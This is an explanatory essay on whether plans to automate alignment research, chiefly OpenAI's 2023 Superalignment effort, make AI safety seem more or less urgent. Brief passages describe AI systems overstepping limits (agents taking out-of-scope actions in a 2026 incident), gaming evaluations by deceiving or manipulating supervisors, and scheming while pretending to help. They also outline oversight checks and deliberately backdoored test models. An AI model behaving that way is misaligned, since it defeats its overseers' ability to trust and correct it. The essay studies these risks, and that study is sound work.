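# Do plans to automate alignment research raise or lower the urgency of AI safety?

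## What did the plans to automate alignment research promise?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what the system has done. The problem is hardest for superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at almost all intellectual tasks. No developer knows how to align one, and some plan to have AI systems do most of the research needed to find out. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the best-known plan of this kind in July 2023 and founded a team, Superalignment, to carry it out. People who worry about AI disagree about how such plans affect everyone else. A company that says a solution is on the way may calm its audience, but it may also convince people who had never thought about alignment that there is a problem to solve.

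### Why human feedback runs out

Alignment covers more than following instructions. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) separates goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do the task someone gives it, from value alignment, which is whether it keeps to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Pachocki gives the example of a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training.

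When OpenAI drew up its plan, its main alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to give answers that the second network scores highly. RLHF worked well on the models of the time. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu reported that people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained this way, to a model 100 times larger that wasn't. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used for the initial training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

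The same three researchers wrote that RLHF is limited because it assumes people can judge the work. People can judge a short answer, but few could find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained to win approval may learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The problem is worse with a superintelligent system, which might deceive or manipulate its supervisors into giving it good marks, as *AISN #14*, a newsletter issue from July 2023, explained to lay readers. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from the same month, Leike told Filan that if AI systems do the work of millions of people, nobody can look at all of it.

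Most work has not yet reached that point. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, described present-day alignment as still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. Leike expects many current methods to stop working in the same way once people can no longer do this.

### A smaller target

Leike published the central idea in *Alignment MVP* (2022), a year before OpenAI's announcement. The title borrows a start-up term, minimal viable product, for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike argued that people may not be able to solve alignment completely, but could aim for a system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research and let it help with the rest. Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet.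 It would also ease a shortage of talent, because an organization could use compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems) to make progress on alignment.

The argument depends on a claim Leike has repeated ever since, that judging research is easier than producing it. Someone who could never design a smartphone can still pick a good one. Leike also argued that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they will not adopt good proposals from other people either, so research by humans alone will stall for the same reason.

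Leike conceded that automating alignment research has a serious drawback. Much of the daily work resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a system that can do alignment research is close to one that can do machine learning research, which might advance AI faster than it advances alignment. In OpenAI's 2022 post, Leike, Schulman and Wu added that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless it was properly aligned first.

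### The announcement of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is a short text that warns about superintelligence and advertises jobs. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade and could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction. They called for new institutions to govern it and admitted that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI".

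Leike and Sutskever proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research with little human help, so that people would not have to find the whole solution themselves. OpenAI would run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align superintelligence in stages. That left the team with the narrower problem of aligning the automated researcher, and they gave a three-step method for it.

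The plans began with a training method that still works when people cannot judge the output unaided. One part of it is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help humans evaluate difficult work. In the simplest example Leike gave Filan, one model writes code, a critic model points out a bug, and a person who would have missed the bug can confirm that it is real. OpenAI reported that in earlier tests on text summaries, critical comments written by a model had raised the number of flaws people found by 50% on average.

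Leike also had a way to measure how often a critic fails to report flaws it can detect. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer. They train one copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the sound one, then count how often the critic mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. The difference between the two success rates is the "discriminator-critique gap".

The other part of the training method is generalization. People supervise the model on problems they can judge, and researchers study whether good behavior carries over to problems people can't judge. The team had started to test this by classing existing problems as easy if a small model got them right and hard if it didn't, then trying to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole set.

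The next step was validation, the search for evidence not already shaped by training. OpenAI planned to automate both the search for bad behavior and interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Leike told Filan that the purpose was to distinguish an automated researcher that wants to help from one that only pretends to and may be steering people toward methods that give it or its successors more power.

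Last, the team would test its checks by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them. The models' hidden goals would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase or running a line of code that does nothing. It would be somewhat reassuring if researchers had to give a model a lot of help before it could lie consistently enough to pass, but if it needed very little, the checks would be weak.

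### How the work was to pass to AI

Leike expected AI systems to take over the team's work one type of task at a time, as they became good at each, rather than replace its members one by one. Some of these tasks are ordinary engineering, such as writing code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results, and Leike expected the wider industry to automate those anyway. Leike wanted the team to concentrate on automating the tasks particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve oversight or what to try after finishing a paper. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with Leike's hope of using systems that only do small, self-contained jobs. Leike replied that people could put the broader aims into the instructions and judge each direction when it was proposed, without waiting years to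 see how it turned out.

Leike said that getting a lot out of such a system would require automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply research output by 10, 100 or even 1,000. If people still do a share *h* of the old workload, and the rest takes them no time, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/*h*. That limit is 10 at 90% automation, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. But people also have to check the results. If a team automates 99% of its tasks but spends time equal to 5% of the old workload on reviewing, *h* is 0.06 and the limit falls to about 17. A team can therefore reach the large multiples only if it can trust most of the output without reading it.

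The automated researcher would work up to aligning superintelligence one generation of models at a time, with each generation helping to align the next. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe*, a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Leike said that nobody knows how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but that aligning the next generation of models is a substantially easier problem.

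In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general plan. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is high enough, Agent N+1 joins the workforce and helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan needs a sound Agent 0 and a small gap in ability between each agent and the next. Every step must also succeed. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

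Leike told Wiblin that the Superalignment team's job was to make capable AI systems trustworthy enough for people to rely on their alignment research. Many readers thought OpenAI was announcing that it would build a very capable AI scientist, but Leike said that was not the team's role, because capable systems would come anyway, from OpenAI or someone else. Since the goal was trustworthiness, Leike could accept a weaker system if it was safer, and an internal researcher does not have to compete with other companies' products. Speaking to Filan, Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier.

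### Promises that others could check

Much of the announcement concerned hopes that no outsider could test at the time. Four parts of it were more definite.

- Compute. OpenAI would dedicate to the problem, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Leike told Filan that this meant everything the company had access to plus everything it had on order.
- A date. The team aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment within four years, so by mid-2027. A footnote set a standard for success: evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community.
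- Recruits. The team had about 20 people and wanted strong machine learning researchers and engineers, including those who had never worked on alignment.
- Shared results. OpenAI planned to share its findings broadly, and counted helping to align other developers' models as part of its work.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, but the idea spread. Researchers at Anthropic cite the 2023 announcement in reporting their own experiments with automated alignment researchers. OpenAI's own goal has become broader. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals, and argues that OpenAI will not make enough progress on alignment without AI systems working alongside its staff. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company has reached an intermediate stage, an "automated research intern" that can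 do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build the full researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

The word "also" marks a change from 2023. Leike's team was to take capable systems as they became available and make them safe to use for alignment. OpenAI now means to build the general research system itself, with alignment as one of its uses, which brings the drawback that Leike conceded in 2022 much closer. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design and build the next generation of AI, but that some people hope it will produce a breakthrough in safety.

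### What would count as urgency

Urgency is how strongly people believe that more must be done about AI risk now, and what they commit to doing. It shows in what people say and spend, the rules that bind developers, and what governments do. Each of these can change without the others.

Stated beliefs are the easiest to find and take the least effort to produce. Pachocki's statement that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence is evidence of what a senior figure is willing to say in public. Resources are the researchers, money and compute that go into safety work, and a pledge of compute counts for less than compute that a team has used. Commitments bind a developer only if someone else can enforce them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but the pause was voluntary and OpenAI could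 end it at will. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Public policy means the laws, agencies and treaties that governments put in place, so a company's call for an international body counts as a stated belief until a government acts on it.

The common objection to plans for automated alignment is that they lower urgency, because people who hear that a company has a plan conclude that the problem is under control. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes companies that publish such plans without calling them frighteningly risky. It argues that these companies conceal how hard the problem is, which helps to keep the wider world from taking AI risk seriously and so makes a slowdown harder to coordinate.

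## How could a promised solution make people more worried instead of less?

A plan can't reassure people about a danger they have never taken seriously. The common objection that automated alignment plans make people complacent applies to those who already worried about superintelligence and then heard that a company was working on it. Other people heard the warning and the plan together in OpenAI's 2023 announcement, and the warning may have been the bigger news to them.

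The argument that such plans raise urgency starts with people like these. No single author seems to have made the whole argument, so this version combines points that people have made separately. It describes four ways a plan could mobilize people, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

### Four ways a plan could raise urgency

Most simply, the promise can come with a credible organization's admission of the danger. When a campaigner says that AI could cause human extinction, listeners may attribute the warning to the campaigner's temperament. The same warning carries more weight from a company that sells AI, because the company seems to be speaking against its own interests. Executives may also find the warning easier to give if they have a plan, since without one they would have to explain why they were still building AI. All this assumes that listeners trust the company,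 notice the warning as well as the plan, and don't dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for a very powerful product. And if OpenAI would have issued the same warning without promising a solution, the plan did not cause the added worry.

A plan can also attract resources, because it turns general worry about superintelligence into a list of experiments that engineers can work on and a company can allocate compute to. People who then build careers on the problem have reason to ask others to take it seriously. But the resources only help safety if the company delivers them as promised, doesn't take them from other safety work, and uses them for research that does more for safety than for AI's general abilities.

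Much of the spending would also come late, once AI systems can do the research. Wiblin, introducing an October 2025 interview with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote that every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, but that none has said what fraction of its AI labor it will redirect to the task. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, considers a company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment both now and once it has human-level systems. If AI made every researcher more productive, the company's alignment research would grow enormously, but so would its work on making AI more capable, and the balance between them would stay the same.

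A promise to solve alignment could raise urgency if it includes a deadline, because it can then fail in public. A promise to solve alignment "in time" commits a company to very little, but if the company says 2027, people can check in 2027. For this to work, people must be able to tell whether the company has succeeded, someone has to keep track, and missing the date must have consequences for the company. People must also draw the right lesson from a missed date. If they blame it on bad management, they learn little about how hard alignment is.

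Finally, trying to solve a problem can show how hard it is. A team that sets out to build an automated alignment researcher may find that its oversight methods fail, which is better evidence of the difficulty than argument. These failures raise urgency only if people recognize them as failures, the company publishes them, and outsiders understand what they mean. The attempt could also hide the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work, because much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

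How often this would happen depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research. People have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, so Carlsmith is optimistic about judging the empirical work. Conceptual research is harder to judge because the main way to test it is for people to think about it. People are therefore likely to notice a failed experiment but might miss a mistake in the reasoning behind a whole safety case.

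### How a plan could calm people

Economists call it moral hazard when insured people take less care because someone else will bear much of the loss. A plan to automate alignment research could have a similar effect, with future AI systems in the role of the insurer. People could come to believe that the problem is being handled, that waiting does little harm, and that capable AI has to come before safety.

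Most people can't judge a technical plan, so they sensibly look at whether competent people seem to be in charge, as airline passengers do. A team with famous leaders, a large budget and a deadline looks like a well-managed project. The details that could move people to act can therefore also reassure them. Even admitting the danger may be reassuring, because a company that speaks frankly about a risk seems responsible, and people may then trust its plan.

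The promised speed gives people a reason to believe that little would be lost by waiting. If automation multiplied research output by 100, as Leike hoped it might, automated researchers would do a year of today's human work in less than four days. A student who believed this could reasonably choose another field, and a legislator could leave the subject to a later session.

*The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of climate policy, shows that people need not be foolish to cut back in this way. In the model, governments can use solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Because this lowers temperatures, the best carbon tax is also lower, so emissions are higher and the move to clean energy is slower. Supporters hope geoengineering will give people time to develop new technology, but in the model it can also weaken the incentive to do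 so by holding down energy and carbon prices. Automated alignment could have the same flaw if the prospect of it discouraged the research needed to make it work.

*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* replies that the amount of work AI systems could safely do would depend on how well developers had prepared, so anyone who wanted the plan to succeed "would want to do a lot of alignment research in advance". There may also be little time to prepare once the systems exist. Cotra told Wiblin that the period between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollable superintelligence might last a year or less. At 100 times the human pace, a year is plenty of time for research that people can trust from the first day. But if they have to spend most of the year working out whether to trust it, they will have lost a great deal by waiting to prepare. This reply is sound, but it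 takes more steps to explain than the claim that AI will do the research.

The last belief, that capable AI has to come first, bears most directly on whether to slow down. If only advanced AI can solve alignment, a pause delays both the danger and the solution. A researcher at Anthropic writes on the company's alignment blog that a definitive solution could easily take many years. The researcher thinks developers can't count on waiting that long before they use early human-level systems, because there is little regulation, the industry is competitive, and powerful AI would bring immense benefits, including to safety research. The researcher still expects that people can muddle through and that a good outcome is likely.

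Governments could change two of the reasons given for why nobody can wait, the lack of regulation and the competition. If people treat both as fixed, they have less cause to demand the rules that would make waiting possible, so believing that nobody can wait would make it more likely to be true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superintelligence would end in human extinction, reject the plan of building AI first and using it to solve alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which disagrees with them, quotes their objection that an AI able to solve the hardest version of the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". Readers who accept this objection will find the plan alarming, because it means a company intends to build the dangerous AI to find out how to make it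 safe. Whether the plan calms people depends partly on which of these arguments they hear first.

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace a series of promised solutions in climate policy from the Rio summit of 1992 to the Paris agreement of 2015. One was carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and puts it underground. Economic modelers adopted it because it made targets cheaper to meet by allowing a slower move away from coal. It got little further than research facilities, but the promise of making new plants "ready" for it helped companies keep building fossil fuel power stations. Each technology in the series began as an optional way to save money and became necessary to meet the targets as governments delayed other measures.

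McLaren and Markusson argue that the promises, even those scientists made in good faith, made costly measures seem less urgent and let politicians repeatedly put off deadlines. Their history cannot establish how much governments would have done without the promises. Voters and industries disliked expensive emission cuts for many reasons, and politicians might have found another excuse. But the order of events is a serious warning for AI. A developer might adopt automated alignment as one approach among several, neglect the others, and later find that it has nothing else to rely on.

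### A small model of the two effects

A simple calculation shows how the effects combine. Let *p* be the chance, as a person sees it, that the danger is real, and *s* the share of the danger that more effort now would remove. The person's urgency, *U*, is then:

*U* = *p* × *s*

This example uses made-up numbers. Suppose that before hearing the plan, a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and that more effort now would remove half of it. Urgency is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. After hearing the plan, the person thinks the danger is twice as likely, but also that AI will deal with much of it later, so extra effort now matters less.

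| Situation | *p* | *s* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| After, with strong reassurance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| After, at the break-even point | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After, with mild reassurance | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

When *p* doubles, *s* can fall by half before urgency drops below its old level. More generally, if *p* grows by a factor of *k*, the break-even value of *s* is its old value divided by *k*. To tell whether a plan raised or lowered urgency, we therefore have to compare how much it changed people's belief in the danger with how much it changed their expectation of a solution.

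People who are already worried have less room to become more worried. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.60 and *s* at 0.50 has an urgency of 0.30. Even if the plan makes this person certain of the danger, their urgency drops if *s* falls below 0.30. If *s* falls to 0.25, their urgency falls to 0.25, while the newcomer's stays the same. The same announcement can therefore mobilize newcomers while reassuring people who were already worried. That may be one reason people who have worked on AI risk for years are quick to see the danger of complacency.

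The value of *s* also depends on the kind of effort. Suppose that before the plan, the person thinks more alignment research would remove 30% of the danger if nothing else changed, and slowing AI development would remove 40%. With *p* at 0.10, the urgency of research is 0.03 and the urgency of a slowdown is 0.04. After the plan, *p* is 0.20. The person still thinks research would remove 30%, because the plan needs researchers to prepare for it. But a slowdown would delay the AI systems that are supposed to do the alignment research, so the person now thinks it would remove only 15%. The urgency of research has doubled to 0.06, while the urgency of a slowdown has fallen to 0.03.

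A plan could bring people and money into alignment research while making a pause less popular. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* comes close to this combination in a footnote. It says that safety-minded companies should spend less on capabilities and more on safety, but expresses some sympathy for the view that they should concentrate on capabilities for a while.

*OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a response from July 2023, welcomes OpenAI's commitment of people and compute but is "deeply, deeply skeptical" that the plan makes the hard parts of the problem any easier. The same month, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued in The Information that OpenAI should pause instead of trying to harness AI. The announcement had plainly not reassured Shapira, though one critic's opinion is little evidence of how other readers reacted.

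The model is a simplification, since people seldom multiply their beliefs together and can feel great urgency without doing anything. It also counts any loss of confidence in a solution as a reason for more effort, but if an attempt at alignment goes badly enough, people may decide that research is hopeless. Their *s* for research would then fall, while their *s* for stopping AI development might rise.

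### Who hears the plan

Researchers are the people most likely to notice what a plan leaves unsolved. A funded open problem appeals to machine learning engineers, and the admission that nobody has a solution makes it more appealing. The promise of automation could still put off someone starting a career, who might wonder whether the job will exist in five years.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They can go on racing forever only if the risk is low. A plan that persuaded both firms that alignment was under control could therefore keep a race going, and evidence that the plan was failing could end it.

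People may not behave like the firms in the model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in a race chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind, under three levels of risk. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk or their attitude to it. The participants played a simplified game and did not run companies, but if executives behave the same way, neither alarm nor reassurance will change their speed much while a rival is ahead.

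Legislators have many other problems and little time for technical detail. An industry plan to automate alignment research gives them a reason to wait, and lobbyists can repeat that reason. The plan can also help a legislator who already wants to act, because a company's own statement that its product might cause extinction is useful at a hearing. The general public mostly sees only a headline, which, depending on the editor, might be about a company that fears human extinction or one that is working to prevent it.

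### Evidence from climate engineering

Researchers have tested a similar question about the climate by telling people about a possible technical fix and seeing whether they still support cutting emissions. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues gave about 3,000 people in the United States and England one of three news stories, followed by an alarming scientific article on climate change. People whose story called for investment in geoengineering were slightly more concerned about the climate than those who had read an unrelated story, and people with opposing values disagreed less about the science. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) gave 2,284 Americans texts on several topics, to hide the study's purpose, then let them donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities.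 Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on donations, clicks on climate petitions or support for a carbon tax, and further tests made a sizable effect unlikely. An earlier survey of nearly 1,000 American adults, reported by EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, contradicted Kahan's result. Reading about machines and other methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions. A later study by some of the same researchers, announced by the University of Michigan's Ford School, did not find that such messages limit support for climate policy.

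These results are only weak evidence about AI. Most people in the studies had heard of climate change long before they heard of geoengineering, while many people first heard about the danger of superintelligence and the plan to deal with it at the same time. Geoengineering also frightens people. In a German experiment, reported in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015), people who learned about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere bought about 0.8 more carbon offsets out of a possible ten, after adjustment for differences in their views and backgrounds. The researchers concluded that many wanted to avoid ever needing the technology. An automated AI safety researcher may sound much more appealing. The experiments also measured how ordinary people responded to a short text, while a few companies and governments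 decide how fast AI develops, over several years and with a great deal of money at stake. Merk and colleagues warned that policymakers and interest groups might react differently from their participants. Gernot Wagner, who ran Facebook experiments with Merk on about 340,000 people and found little effect in either direction, told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

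## Did the plans make superintelligence risk a respectable subject?

A subject is respectable when people can raise it at work, in print or before a legislature without losing standing. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a plan on its website that described the risk of superintelligence, under the names of its chief scientist and its head of alignment. Many outsiders had associated that fear with a few eccentric writers. The plan may have helped make the subject respectable, but it was not the only cause, because the most prominent warnings came before it.

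### The warnings that came before

Altman had warned about the danger since 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz recall this in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an April 2026 New Yorker article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Altman wrote on a personal blog that a superhuman machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone, because it might not care about people and might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

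Many AI researchers also took the problem seriously before OpenAI had a plan. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, cites a survey in which 58% of respondents called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important, and only 4% said it was not a real one. He was answering Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had said that most of the machine learning community did not expect misalignment to be a problem. But survey answers are private, and a researcher can call alignment very important in a survey without ever mentioning it to colleagues.

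The public warnings of 2023 came in quick succession:

- In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), its open letter drew over 30,000 signatures, a great deal of media attention and heartfelt criticism from many people in AI policy.
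- At the end of May Altman and other AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- On July 5 OpenAI announced Superalignment. By then, as Capelouto (2023), in *What experts make of OpenAI’s efforts to tackle ‘superintelligence’*, pointed out the same day, the company had already expressed concern about superintelligence and called for a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

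Governments were paying attention too. Altman had met at least 100 federal lawmakers in the months before the announcement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI*. Britain had a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, led by Ian Hogarth, who had written a Financial Times article calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI".

So the plan can't have been what first allowed executives, journalists or governments to talk about extinction. The May statement is a better candidate, because leaders of rival companies signed it, which made it harder to dismiss as one company's publicity. ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have done more than either to make the subject respectable, since people who had used them could more easily imagine something smarter.

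### What the plan could add

The people who signed the May statement called for making the risk a priority but proposed no work on it. Five weeks later Leike and Sutskever announced a team to address the same risk, with a large share of compute and a target date. They also wrote that existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", which is unusual for a company to publish about its own methods. Mowshowitz was delighted that they had written "will not" rather than "may not", and gave their introduction an A+.

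They also called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited people who had never worked on it to switch. This matters for respectability because machine learning researchers build careers on experiments, and much of the earlier writing about superintelligence consisted of thought experiments. A researcher who might hesitate to tell colleagues about a new interest in the end of the world could easily tell them about a new way to supervise large models.

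That idea also predates the announcement. Aschenbrenner (2023) argued on March 29, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, that alignment was a machine learning problem and was becoming a real science. Aschenbrenner wrote that people watching from a distance tended to think AI safety was already crowded and well funded, and might find its best-known advocate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, "pretty crazy". Aschenbrenner estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman systems had about seven members. By July, Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team and was a credited contributor to the announcement.

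OpenAI therefore took up an argument that one of its future employees had published a few months before. The argument reached many more people under OpenAI's name, and it came with an offer of work. Nat McAleese, another member of the team, wrote on Twitter that superintelligence was "a real danger" and posted a reading list for scientists and engineers who didn't understand why anyone took rogue AI seriously. The May statement had given such people a reason to worry but hadn't suggested specific experiments they could run.

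Mowshowitz objected that alignment draws on many disciplines. Leike replied in the comments that the original wording had been too strong and expressed regret for it, but said that some of the core difficulties really were machine learning problems.

### What the newspapers repeated

Reporters emphasized the warning about human extinction. The South China Morning Post ran a Reuters story about OpenAI's new team with the sentence about extinction directly under the headline. Fox News opened its story with an OpenAI co-founder's warning that superintelligence must be controlled to prevent human extinction. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that the company "now fears" extinction is a real possibility.

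The word "now" makes the fear sound new, but Altman had signed the extinction statement in May and had written about the same danger eight years earlier. Newspapers could report an old fear as news because there was a new team with a budget to write about. In November, when a leadership crisis at OpenAI made Sutskever famous, Mollman (2023) quoted the sentence again in Fortune to explain what Sutskever had been working on.

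Some journalists were suspicious. Engadget advised readers to be skeptical both of Altman's calls for regulation and of the new team, partly because of where they directed the public's attention. The Decoder's *Superalignment* mentioned growing criticism that stories of extinction were meant to distract people from the harm AI was already doing. In March, the pause letter had exposed the same division between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about what powerful AI might do later. For readers in the first group, support from a large AI company could make the fear of superintelligence less respectable, because the company seemed to want them to worry about it.

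This coverage shows that the warning reached a general audience. The articles contain no evidence on whether readers took it more seriously because it came with a plan.

### Praise for the warning, doubt about the plan

People who already worried about superintelligence mostly welcomed the announcement but disliked the method. Wiblin thought even people who disagreed about the size of the risk could agree that the new team was a good thing. Alex Lawsen was also pleased, and liked that OpenAI distinguished this work from its existing safety efforts, which would continue alongside it.

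Mowshowitz's reaction to the plan itself began "Oh no." One of his objections was the drawback Leike had conceded in 2022, that such a system could do capabilities research just as well. He also thought that using one system to align the next would be like a game of telephone, with small flaws growing as they were passed on. Leike answered that if people use a new technique from system B to align system C, they are relying on the technique, and B's own flaws need not carry over. That is a fair reply as long as people can judge the technique for themselves. If they have to rely on B's assessment of it, B's flaws could still be passed on to C.

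Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Reuters that developers have to solve alignment before they build human-level AI, or they won't control it. Leike responded that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a roughly human-level system needs much less of it. Leahy called this "a sensible point" and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level.

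Two other critics argued over whether OpenAI was giving up enough for its promise to mean anything. Jeffrey Ladish saw the promised compute as a strong sign that OpenAI was doing more than talking. Oliver Habryka disagreed, arguing that a model that is easier to steer is also easier to sell. He predicted that the team would mostly do work with an immediate commercial use. Leike said that some of the work would be commercially useful but most probably would not, and gave interpretability as an example. Their disagreement affects how much credibility the warning of extinction gained, because a company gives up less than it appears to when it funds research it would have wanted anyway.

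None of these people needed convincing that the subject was serious, so their praise is weak evidence that the plan won anyone over. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known skeptic about extinction risk from AI, is a more useful case. He objected that nobody "solves" safety for cars, jet engines or human societies, least of all in four years, because making things reliable takes continuous refinement. Cotra agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all, but added that progress could be frighteningly fast and that people might not have time to go step by step. The announcement got LeCun to discuss how to make advanced AI safe, but there is no sign that it changed his mind about the danger.

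### Shapira's reply

Liron Shapira's first response to OpenAI's plan was "That's awesome." Shapira wrote that the plan was more than any competitor was doing, and that OpenAI had invited criticism if it failed to meet its own standard. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, then demanded a binding promise that OpenAI would abandon capabilities research if it had not solved alignment within four years. Shapira replied that this was "the obvious sane thing" to do alongside recognizing the problem. Later that month, The Information published Shapira's call for OpenAI to pause.

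The announcement supplied the premises for that conclusion, because Leike and Sutskever admitted in it both the danger and the lack of a solution. Their reason to carry on was that an automated researcher would find one. A reader who doubts that can cite both admissions on OpenAI's authority and ask why the company is still building.

This is the best argument that the plan gave people a reason to act. Critics could demand a halt without first proving that the danger was real, because OpenAI had conceded it. But OpenAI made that concession in its warning, which it could have published without the plan, and Altman had already conceded much the same in May. The argument for a halt also depends on what happens if only one company stops. If capable systems were coming anyway, as Leike believed, a pause by OpenAI alone would mostly change who built them.

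Mowshowitz wanted a commitment to halt, preferably one that covered other labs too. But he thought Miller's version, which required a company to stop unless its safety team succeeded, would give the company a strong motive to decide that the team had succeeded.

### Inside OpenAI

The program had prestige within the company. Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, made superintelligence alignment his main research focus, and told MIT Technology Review it was "obviously important" that no superintelligence anyone builds goes rogue. His move gave ambitious colleagues less reason to see the subject as low-status.

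Some of that concern predated the team. Farrow and Marantz report that in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize for alignment research and began to argue for a team inside OpenAI. Leike told them that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". An alignment team can only help a company retain people who already care about alignment. The program may well have raised the standing of safety work at OpenAI, but it was partly a response to employees who already considered the subject respectable.

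### A milder tone, and then a sharper one

OpenAI's leaders did not keep talking about extinction after the announcement, which suggests that it had not settled the matter. In June 2025 Altman published a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, which said the takeoff toward superintelligence was already under way and promised that "We'll all get better stuff." Farrow and Marantz write that Altman still admitted alignment was unsolved, but presented it as an inconvenience comparable to the algorithms that keep people scrolling through Instagram. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summed up the post's thesis as AI being "all upside". That summary overlooks the passage on alignment but describes the post's mood reasonably well.

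Altman sounded less cheerful a month later in an interview with the podcaster Theo Von, where he agreed with almost all of the host's fears about AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Mowshowitz thinks Altman has emphasized the risks when it was useful and played them down when it wasn't, but allows that Altman may have been candid for longer than was good for business.

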